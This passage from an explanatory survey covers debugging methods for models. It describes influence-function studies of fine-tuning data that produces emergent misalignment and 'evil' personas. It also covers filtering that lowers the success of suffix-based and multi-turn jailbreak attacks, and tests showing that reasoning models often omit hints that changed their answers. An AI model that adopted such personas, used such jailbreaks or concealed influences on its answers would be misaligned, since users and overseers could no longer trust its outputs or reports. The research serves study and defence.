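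Removing a fifth of the training examples at random barely changed the rate. The influence scores therefore predicted the direction of both effects, and they also did so on two other datasets, which contained bad advice about cars and education. Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted very little.

The composition of the bad advice mattered more than the amount, so removing some of it can make a model worse. A random 5% of the examples, about 295, misaligned the model slightly more than the full dataset did. Dropping the least influential fifth leaves plenty of bad advice and raises the share of the most influential examples.

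The researchers also divided the ranking into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points below. The rates between these extremes mostly followed the ranking. This is useful evidence because a method that identified only a few extreme examples would also have passed the simpler test.

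The scores may partly measure how well an example teaches a model to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. They may behave better on other subjects partly because they learned the bad career advice less thoroughly.

### Detecting bad examples and ranking their effects

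WildGuard's results in the table may be weak because every example was bad advice, and the classifier is designed to separate harmful text from harmless text. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a dataset that was half good advice and half bad.

The separation was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. WildGuard's scores had an AUC of 0.9998, and the influence scores had an AUC of 0.9171. Yet removing the fifth of examples with the highest influence scores left the models slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth with the highest WildGuard scores.

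If 50 of 100 examples are bad, removing WildGuard's top 20 leaves 30 bad ones, because all 20 are bad. About 96% of the influence method's top 20 are bad, so removing them leaves almost 31. The influence method leaves slightly more bad advice in the data but still does better, because the bad examples it removes have larger effects. WildGuard identifies bad examples almost perfectly, but it doesn't measure how much each one affects the model.

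The advantage was small, and WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much overall. Paulo and colleagues also acknowledge that WildGuard's scores were not designed to grade examples that are all harmful, and that a better measure of harmfulness might exist. A developer with a mixture of good and bad data could reasonably start with a classifier, which needs less compute. Influence scores are more useful when all the examples look equally bad or equally innocent.

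### What the ranking leaves unexplained

Low-influence examples can still cause misalignment. Training on just 5% of the bad advice, selected for low influence, produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, while the original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. A model trained without the most influential fifth still misbehaved in 40% of its answers. For a dataset like this one, discarding all of it would be better than filtering it.

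The scores also do not explain why some examples have more effect than others. The most influential examples included advice to avoid all formal education and post randomly on social media, and a recommendation that a paralegal who wants to enter technology should learn COBOL or typewriting. One of the least influential suggested a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not malicious.

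Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the user's vulnerability. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. The correlation with wrongness is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The two comparisons differ in several ways, including the model, so they don't directly contradict each other.

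Which training examples most influence a behaviour seems to depend on the model. Influence rankings from different training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually still worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. Scores from the same family of models did not clearly transfer better than scores from a different family. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of harmful examples for one model will be right for its replacement.

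### From one answer to a trait

An influence calculation can start from a single answer, but the result then reflects everything in that answer, not just the behaviour being studied. Kowal and colleagues give an example from a model they had fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, which have more to do with the answer's incidental vocabulary than with its malice.

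Their remedy is to measure a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). The new behaviour measure is how far the activity a(x), produced by a text x, points in that direction:

φ = vᵀa(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version identified groups of examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

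Two shortcuts avoid calculating gradients. One compares the activity for a training answer y with the activity for the answer y′ that the model would have given on its own:

score = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

If the training answer is more "evil" than the model's own, training on it should make the model more "evil". The simpler vector filter uses only vᵀa(x, y). It saves the time needed to generate y′, but it can give a high score to text that the model would have produced anyway and would learn little from. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method (excluding the time to calculate the Hessian), 142 seconds with the comparison to the model's own answer, and 57 seconds with the vector filter.

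Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half benign and half bad: opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had a language model rate how "evil" the answers were. The full method did best on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On mathematics, where the bad examples merely contained wrong reasoning, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy, the comparison shortcut did best on two of the four datasets.

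The result on real data was less favourable to the full method. The researchers trained a base model on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67. It raised the "evil" score only from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, so there was little harm to remove. Training on just the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. No other method did better. Some of this benefit may come from using less data, because the "evil" score generally rose with the size of the training set.

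The study also used a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by features, then removed whole groups rather than single examples, in order of influence. Grouping by concept again reduced the "evil" trait more than ordinary influence did. The difference was largest when the researchers removed between 25% and 80% of the data, which is a lot for most developers to lose. The features also came from Gemma, so the groups reflect how Gemma sorts the text, and Qwen may have sorted it differently during training.

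Two methods can both pass the retraining test and still score training examples differently. On three of the four datasets, ordinary influence scores and concept-based ones had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45. Each ranking can predict the effect of removing its top examples even if the two disagree about many of the examples in the middle.

### A million ordinary examples

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model easier to talk into harmful answers, even when no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues apply gradient similarity to this problem. To search a dataset of realistic size, they drop the Hessian, calculate gradients only in the last four blocks of the network, and compress the result for each layer to 64 numbers. This lets them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight specialised processors.

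The first test was whether gradients link insecure training code to the harmful answers it causes on other subjects. Each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples was scored by the average similarity of its gradient to the gradients of harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure code. These scores separated insecure from secure examples with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model (0.5 is chance). In the same models before fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.431 and 0.552. The link was therefore clear only in the Mistral model after fine-tuning, so this version of the test would not have warned a developer in advance.

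The scoring method was also fragile. When the Qwen model processed the Mistral model's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, which means the method usually gave secure code the higher score. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain models to test these code scores. An AUC measures only how well scores separate two labelled groups, and WildGuard's results show that this may be a poor guide to the effects of training on the examples.

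They did retrain for their main experiment. They compared every example in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, then trained several models on the rest, three times each. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which an automated attack got a harmful answer. The attack adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string to make the model comply.

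| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth removed by a language-model judge | Fifth removed by gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The study's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0. Performance on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills stayed mostly similar. The success rate of a second attack, which approaches the harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell less, by 3 to 7 points.

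All the gradients came from one small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, yet the filtering helped models from three families. The transfer looks better than what Paulo and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. The choice of model may matter less for finding examples that weaken safety in general than for ranking bad advice by how far its effects spread. Reddy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the poor transfer in their code experiment.

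The amount of data removed also matters. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time after 20% of the data was removed. After 40% was removed, it succeeded 39% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering. Past some point, the method apparently removes examples that were helping to keep the model safe. A developer would have to find that point by retraining with several different amounts removed.

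Reddy and colleagues then looked at what kinds of examples the filter removed unusually often. In one mathematics subset, removed examples contained Python error messages 1.71 times as often as kept ones. The filter also tended to remove simple coding tasks and word problems with plain arithmetic. One possible reason is that direct answers teach a habit of immediate compliance. The researchers call these patterns suggestive because they have not retrained the model with only the error messages removed.

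The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets about harmful requests, including a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Training on refusals should usually make a model safer, but their gradients may resemble those of unsafe answers because both involve the same harmful subjects. If so, this is another case of attribution responding to the topic instead of the behaviour. The improvement after retraining shows that removing this fifth of the data helped overall, but not that every example in it was harmful.

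### Searching for the origins of a persona

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning data strengthens characters that the model learned in pre-training. If so, the fine-tuning data only partly explains the changed behaviour. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have taught the model those characters. The pre-training data of their four open models is not public, so they instead searched one million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics.

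One study took 23 of the internal features that could produce misaligned answers when strengthened, and ranked documents by how active each feature was, on average, while the model read them. This is much simpler than an influence calculation but still took up to about eight days for the largest model. The top documents often concerned villains or coercive control. Sarcasm features responded to tone across many subjects, so style seems to matter more than topic for these features.

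To test the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking found text that moves the model in the expected direction. But the documents led to a misalignment rate of at most 4.58%, even when the researchers lightly edited them into answers, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

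After training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the selected documents, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers in 10.42% of cases, compared with 3.96% when the source documents were random. Over four comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the selected documents, so the choice of documents had an effect beyond that of the question-and-answer format. However, the statistical test treats all answers as independent, and Vetter and colleagues point out that they came from only eight questions and single training runs, so the result is less certain than it appears.

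The search can't show where the features came from. A feature may respond strongly to a story about a villain without having been learned from such stories, and the models may never have seen these documents. Testing this would require pre-training models with and without this kind of text, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford. For now, their ranking can be used to choose what to remove in such an experiment.

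### What a developer can trace

A developer who wants to explain one bad answer can calculate its gradient and read the training examples with the highest scores. This may reveal an obvious match, such as an example that contains nearly the same answer. But all of these studies measured averages over many answers, so none tested whether removing those examples would change one particular answer. The effect of removing a few examples from a dataset of thousands could easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data.

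Traits are a better target. The developer can score training examples by combining the gradients of many answers or by using a concept direction, then remove the highest-scoring examples and measure the trait again. If those examples have something in common, such as error messages or overconfident advice, the next step is to remove every example of that type, including those with low scores, and compare the result with removing an equal number of other examples. This comparison tests whether the shared property contributes to the trait or is only correlated with it.

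The effect of a whole dataset is the easiest to establish, because the developer can train with and without it and doesn't need scores for individual examples. In a large mixture, the scores can suggest which dataset to leave out first. Adding up the scores would be a poor substitute for the experiment, because the formula describes small changes and the effects of many examples need not add up. In the career-advice data, 295 random examples did about as much harm as all 5,900, so removing any one example from the full set might have made little difference.

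## Explanations of a single output, tested against known causes

Influence scores connect a behaviour to the training data, but many developers want to know which parts of the input produced one puzzling answer. Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a score, such as one number per word or pixel. For an image, the scores form a map that highlights some areas more than others.

Such a map can look convincing even when it is wrong. To test the methods, researchers plant a fault in a model, so that they know the correct explanation in advance, and check whether each method identifies the fault.

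### How attribution divides an output

Two of the most common methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, divide up the difference between the model's output on one input and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. For an input x with p features, the scores φ satisfy:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The name for this property is completeness.

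SHAP applies Shapley values, used earlier to divide a drop in accuracy among several shifts, to the features of one input. Suppose the message-sorting program gives a message a "refund" score of 2 if it contains only the word "money", 0 if only "back", 10 if both and 0 if neither. If we add "money" first, the score rises by 2, and adding "back" then raises it by 8. In the other order, "back" adds 0 and "money" adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 for "money" and 4 for "back", which sum to the full score of 10.

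Integrated gradients moves gradually from a baseline b to the input x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The two methods can disagree even though both are complete. For f = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because neither has any effect alone. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

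SHAP also has to fill in a value for a missing feature, and the choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose informal messages are usually short, and the program uses only length. The interventional version of SHAP varies informality and length independently, so informality scores zero. The conditional version fills in lengths typical of informal messages, so informality gets a score even though the program ignores it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging, but notes the objection that it runs the model on combinations that never occur in real data. For a similar reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, such as masking a word, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that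 way.

Underspecification adds another difficulty, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. In simulations from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the ranking of two correlated, equally useful features flipped about half the time. A ranking that is correct for one model can therefore be wrong for an equally accurate replacement.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

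A developer usually wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't answer this in general. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

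The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose informality is the only feature and takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Completeness then requires its score to equal the output minus the average output. The table shows three models, each given a message with informality 1.

| Model | Outputs at 0, 1, 2 | Average | Score at 1 | Effect of making it more formal | Effect of making it more informal |
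|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4, 3, −1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| g | 0, 3, 3 | 2 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| h | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Models f and g both score +1, but a more formal version of the message raises the output of f by 1 and lowers that of g by 3. A developer would naturally read +1 as "informality raises the output", which is wrong for this change in f. Model h scores 0, although any change in informality moves its output by 2. The score misleads because it depends on outputs far from the change in question. For example, model f has a very low output at 2, which lowers its average and so raises its score at 1.

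The theorem generalises this. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Suppose a tester uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "more informality raises the output" and "more informality lowers it". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then:

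specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Random guessing already achieves a sum of 1. The proof requires a feature with a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few distinct values, so the three-value example only illustrates it. The baseline must include values outside the range the tester cares about. The possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, and neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

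This is a worst-case result, and the models on which a method fails might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets but not on images. However, each image feature was a single pixel, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a map can identify a whole object.

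Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The developer can also change the input and rerun the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the developer wants to detect whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by at least 1%. By the researchers' formula, five random trials would detect such an effect about 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, a similar success rate would take about 20,000 trials.

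Another option is to choose a baseline that matches the question. With the formal version of the message as the baseline, f scores 3 − 4 = −1 and g scores 3 − 0 = +3, which is the effect of informality between the two versions. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this by attributing the change between two inputs instead of the output on one. The developer has to run the model on both versions, which already gives the total change, so the attribution is useful only for dividing that change among several edits.

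### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used attribution to suggest causes and then tested them. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the design of recently published systems. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital system, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

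The researchers made maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. But many also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

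The swaps are much better evidence than the maps. Each swap replaced one set of letters with another, and the odds moved in opposite directions, so the result depends on which letters were present, not just on whether there were any. But the figures come from one pair of X-rays and one other image, so they don't show how often the letters determine the answer.

Testing at a new hospital would not have found every shortcut. The shoulder difference also existed in the Spanish data, so a model could rely on it and still do well there. Maps can miss shortcuts too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection, differ in sharpness and contrast. A model could use either difference, but a map couldn't highlight them because they have no specific location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*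 (2025) reports that models can predict a patient's sex from X-rays in which people can't see it, so a person might look at the right area and notice nothing.

### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers emphasise higher scores of 0.78 to 0.98, but these come from a more lenient comparison that adjusts the ideal map using each method's own map of the empty background.

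The methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a model that had learned the correct label. Several methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the weights in the network's upper layers, so those maps can't reflect what the upper layers had learned.

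In the bird test, the researchers knew that the background was the shortcut. Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the tester doesn't know the shortcut, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one task, a model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to all the training images of one age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into that group, and as sound if no planted cue moved more than 10%. The table shows how similar the maps were, on the same scale.

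| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, on X-rays without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A tester who suspects the tag can confirm that the faulty model's map highlights it. But the sound model's map highlights it almost as much, so the tester might wrongly reject the sound model.

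The last row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here. The results are slightly better than that, because for three of the methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so the fault did change them. But a developer normally has no copy of the model without the fault to compare against, and an unusual map of an untagged X-ray doesn't reveal that the problem is a tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even if the tester knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

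The false alarms have since become a more serious concern. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help predict the label. The third had no watermarks. Only the networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC for separating dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label.

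All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network.

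A map that highlights a watermark isn't necessarily wrong. A network might use a useless watermark in order to subtract it from the picture, and an unfamiliar one can disturb the network. But the maps barely help a developer tell faulty models from sound ones. The result also casts doubt on earlier successes, because many well-known shortcuts, including the letters on X-rays, are sharp and easy to see. DeGrave and colleagues' conclusion is credible because of their edits.

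### How people use the maps

The 2020 tests included a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, but mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the model with the background shortcut. Most noticed that its maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it.

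In the 2022 study, 200 people rated models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. One group saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. Another group saw the most influential training examples. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
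|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad maps lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 wouldn't stop a release. People who saw training examples gave every model a 3, which suggests general caution more than detection of the fault.

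In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people without expertise noticed more bias in biased models when the display was easier to understand, and trusted those models less. But changing the display's design could also raise their trust without any change to the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who saw uninformative explanation maps predicted a classifier's decisions less well than people who saw none.

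### Minimal rewrites that flip the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change. For example, a model that predicts high risk for a patient might have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Such an explanation avoids the problem with models f and g because anyone can test it by making the change and running the model again.

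There may be many such changes, though. The program might assign a message a different topic if the writer either drops the slang or adds a greeting, and each rewrite suggests a different fault. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can have all the properties people might want from such explanations, so different methods address slightly different questions. The developer also has to check that each rewrite keeps the message's content.

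Developers can ask a language model to rewrite an input so that its answer would change, then give it this counterfactual as a new input to see whether the answer does change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that the rewrites often failed to produce the intended answer, especially in mathematics, and that the result depended heavily on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context. A test should therefore start a new conversation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), leading models almost always managed to flip their answers, but made much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, they usually changed too little to flip the answer.

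The latest results are more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its rewrites flipped its answer. The rewrites mostly stayed close to the original text. This is consistent with the 2025 finding about unnecessary changes, which came from tables of numbers, where researchers can measure the smallest sufficient change. A rewritten paragraph can be close in meaning to the original and still contain several edits that had no effect on the answer. The developer can find these edits by undoing them one at a time.

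### A model's own stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a user's suggested answer. If the model's answer changes, the hint is a known cause, and the reasoning should mention it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested how often reasoning models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a hint that changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training method than on size. The rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged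 a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases.

These rates are hard to measure precisely because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers may simply be shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

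Models might be less able to report the effect of tone or style than the effect of hints, which are explicit statements. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its program proposes features that might affect a model's decisions, then checks whether each one does so without being cited as a justification in the model's reasoning. The hidden influences it found in seven models included an applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

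A cue can also have an effect that isn't visible in any single sentence of the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps. To locate such an effect, the researchers restart the model many times from each of several points in its reasoning and compare the distributions of answers.

A high acknowledgement rate doesn't show that a model explains its answers accurately, because a model that claimed to rely on everything would score 100%. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) therefore counts two errors: omission, where the model leaves out information that influenced its answer, and false attribution, where it names information that did not. On its measure, a model that always or never claims an influence scores 0.50, the same as guessing. The study also reports that training on counterfactual examples makes models better at stating what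 influenced their answers.

### From one output to a fault

A map, a rewrite or a stated reason gives the developer a hypothesis about one case. The developer can test it by changing the suspected feature while keeping the content the same, then comparing the effect with the effects of other edits of similar size. If changing the feature has a much larger effect, the model used it for that input.

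A confirmed hypothesis doesn't show how common the fault is, or that it always shifts the output in the same direction. In the clinical benchmark, hedging led models to recommend tests for one patient and to stop recommending them for another. To estimate how common the fault is, the developer needs many cases, like those Ravuru and Srivastava screen before editing any text.

An explanation of one output also can't show where the fault came from. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the watermark stood out whether it was a useful cue in the training data, a useless one, or absent. DeGrave and colleagues could explain why their networks relied on letters and shoulders only because they also examined the training data. When they averaged the X-rays from each source, the letters and image borders differed visibly between the positive and negative collections.

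## Explanations of a subset of cases, tested against known causes

A developer has to compare groups of cases to find out how common a fault is and when it occurs. The developer can define the groups in advance or search the data for groups where the model does badly.

Groups named in advance are usually based on something the developer already records, such as a hospital, a dialect or a product setting like ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Comparing accuracy across a few of them is simple, and the worst one is unlikely to look bad only by chance. But someone has to think of the right group and record which cases belong to it.

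Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give an example where this is difficult. Some networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. They often make mistakes on patients without a drain, and can miss a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet. A hospital that suspected this problem could easily measure it if its records identified which X-rays show a drain, but they may not.

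### Searching for weak groups

Domino searches for such groups in three steps. It first uses a model such as CLIP to turn each picture into an embedding, so that similar pictures are close together. CLIP also places phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy street is near the words "snowy street".

The second step sorts the cases into groups. Sorting by embedding alone would put similar pictures together whether or not the model had classified them correctly. Domino therefore also uses the true label y and the model's prediction ŷ. It looks for the groups that make the whole dataset most probable, where the score for a case with embedding z is:

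sum over groups j of P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The number γ sets how much the grouping depends on the kind of error rather than the appearance of the pictures. At zero, only appearance matters. If γ is very large, each group contains one kind of error, such as every picture in which the model wrongly reports a bird, whatever the pictures look like. A value in between can produce a group such as empty skies that the model mistakes for birds.

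In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For a group of missed giraffes, this removes what giraffes have in common, so the description can be about what is unusual in this group. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases and picks the one closest to the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on three kinds of planted weakness: groups that were rare in the training data, groups that broke a correlation the model could use as a shortcut, and groups with many wrong labels. Across 1,235 combinations of dataset, model and planted group, Domino found the right group 36% of the time, while no earlier method exceeded 23%. For ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked first correctly named the group in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness.

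Domino missed almost two-thirds of the planted groups, so a search that finds nothing is little evidence that a model has no weak groups. For shortcuts in photographs, the much simpler method of separating cases by true label and prediction did better than Domino's sorting step. This is probably because a strong shortcut produces mostly one kind of error. If a model uses sky to detect birds, most of its false alarms will be photographs of empty sky. A developer who suspects a shortcut could therefore start by looking through the false alarms and the missed cases separately.

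Domino needs only the model's predictions, while *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022) searches the model's last hidden layer for regions with many errors. It found weak groups in image models, text models and recommender systems. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings with those of the trained image models themselves, CLIP's gave considerably better results overall, but the difference was much smaller for shortcuts. This makes sense because a model that relies on a feature is likely to represent it internally.

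### Grouping cases by their explanations

These searches depend on the model's errors, so they can't find a shortcut that still works on all the available data. SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, can find one because it groups cases, including those the model gets right, by their attribution maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to classifiers for a public collection of about 10,000 photographs.

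They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output and works backwards, and each unit divides its score R among the units that feed into it:

Rᵢ = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / total input to j) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to a common size, measures how similar they are, and looks for clusters. The similarities also suggest how many clusters to use, though *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls choosing this number a critical decision.

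For one of the classifiers, the horse photographs formed four clusters. The maps highlighted horses and riders in one cluster, and hurdles and other parts of the scene in another. In the other two, they highlighted a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. SpRAy put upright and wide photographs with the tag in separate clusters, although the shortcut was the same in both, so the number of clusters can differ from the number of faults.

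Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly reduced the classifier's confidence in "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the output of a deep network fine-tuned on the same collection, so that model did not rely on the shortcut even though it was available in the data.

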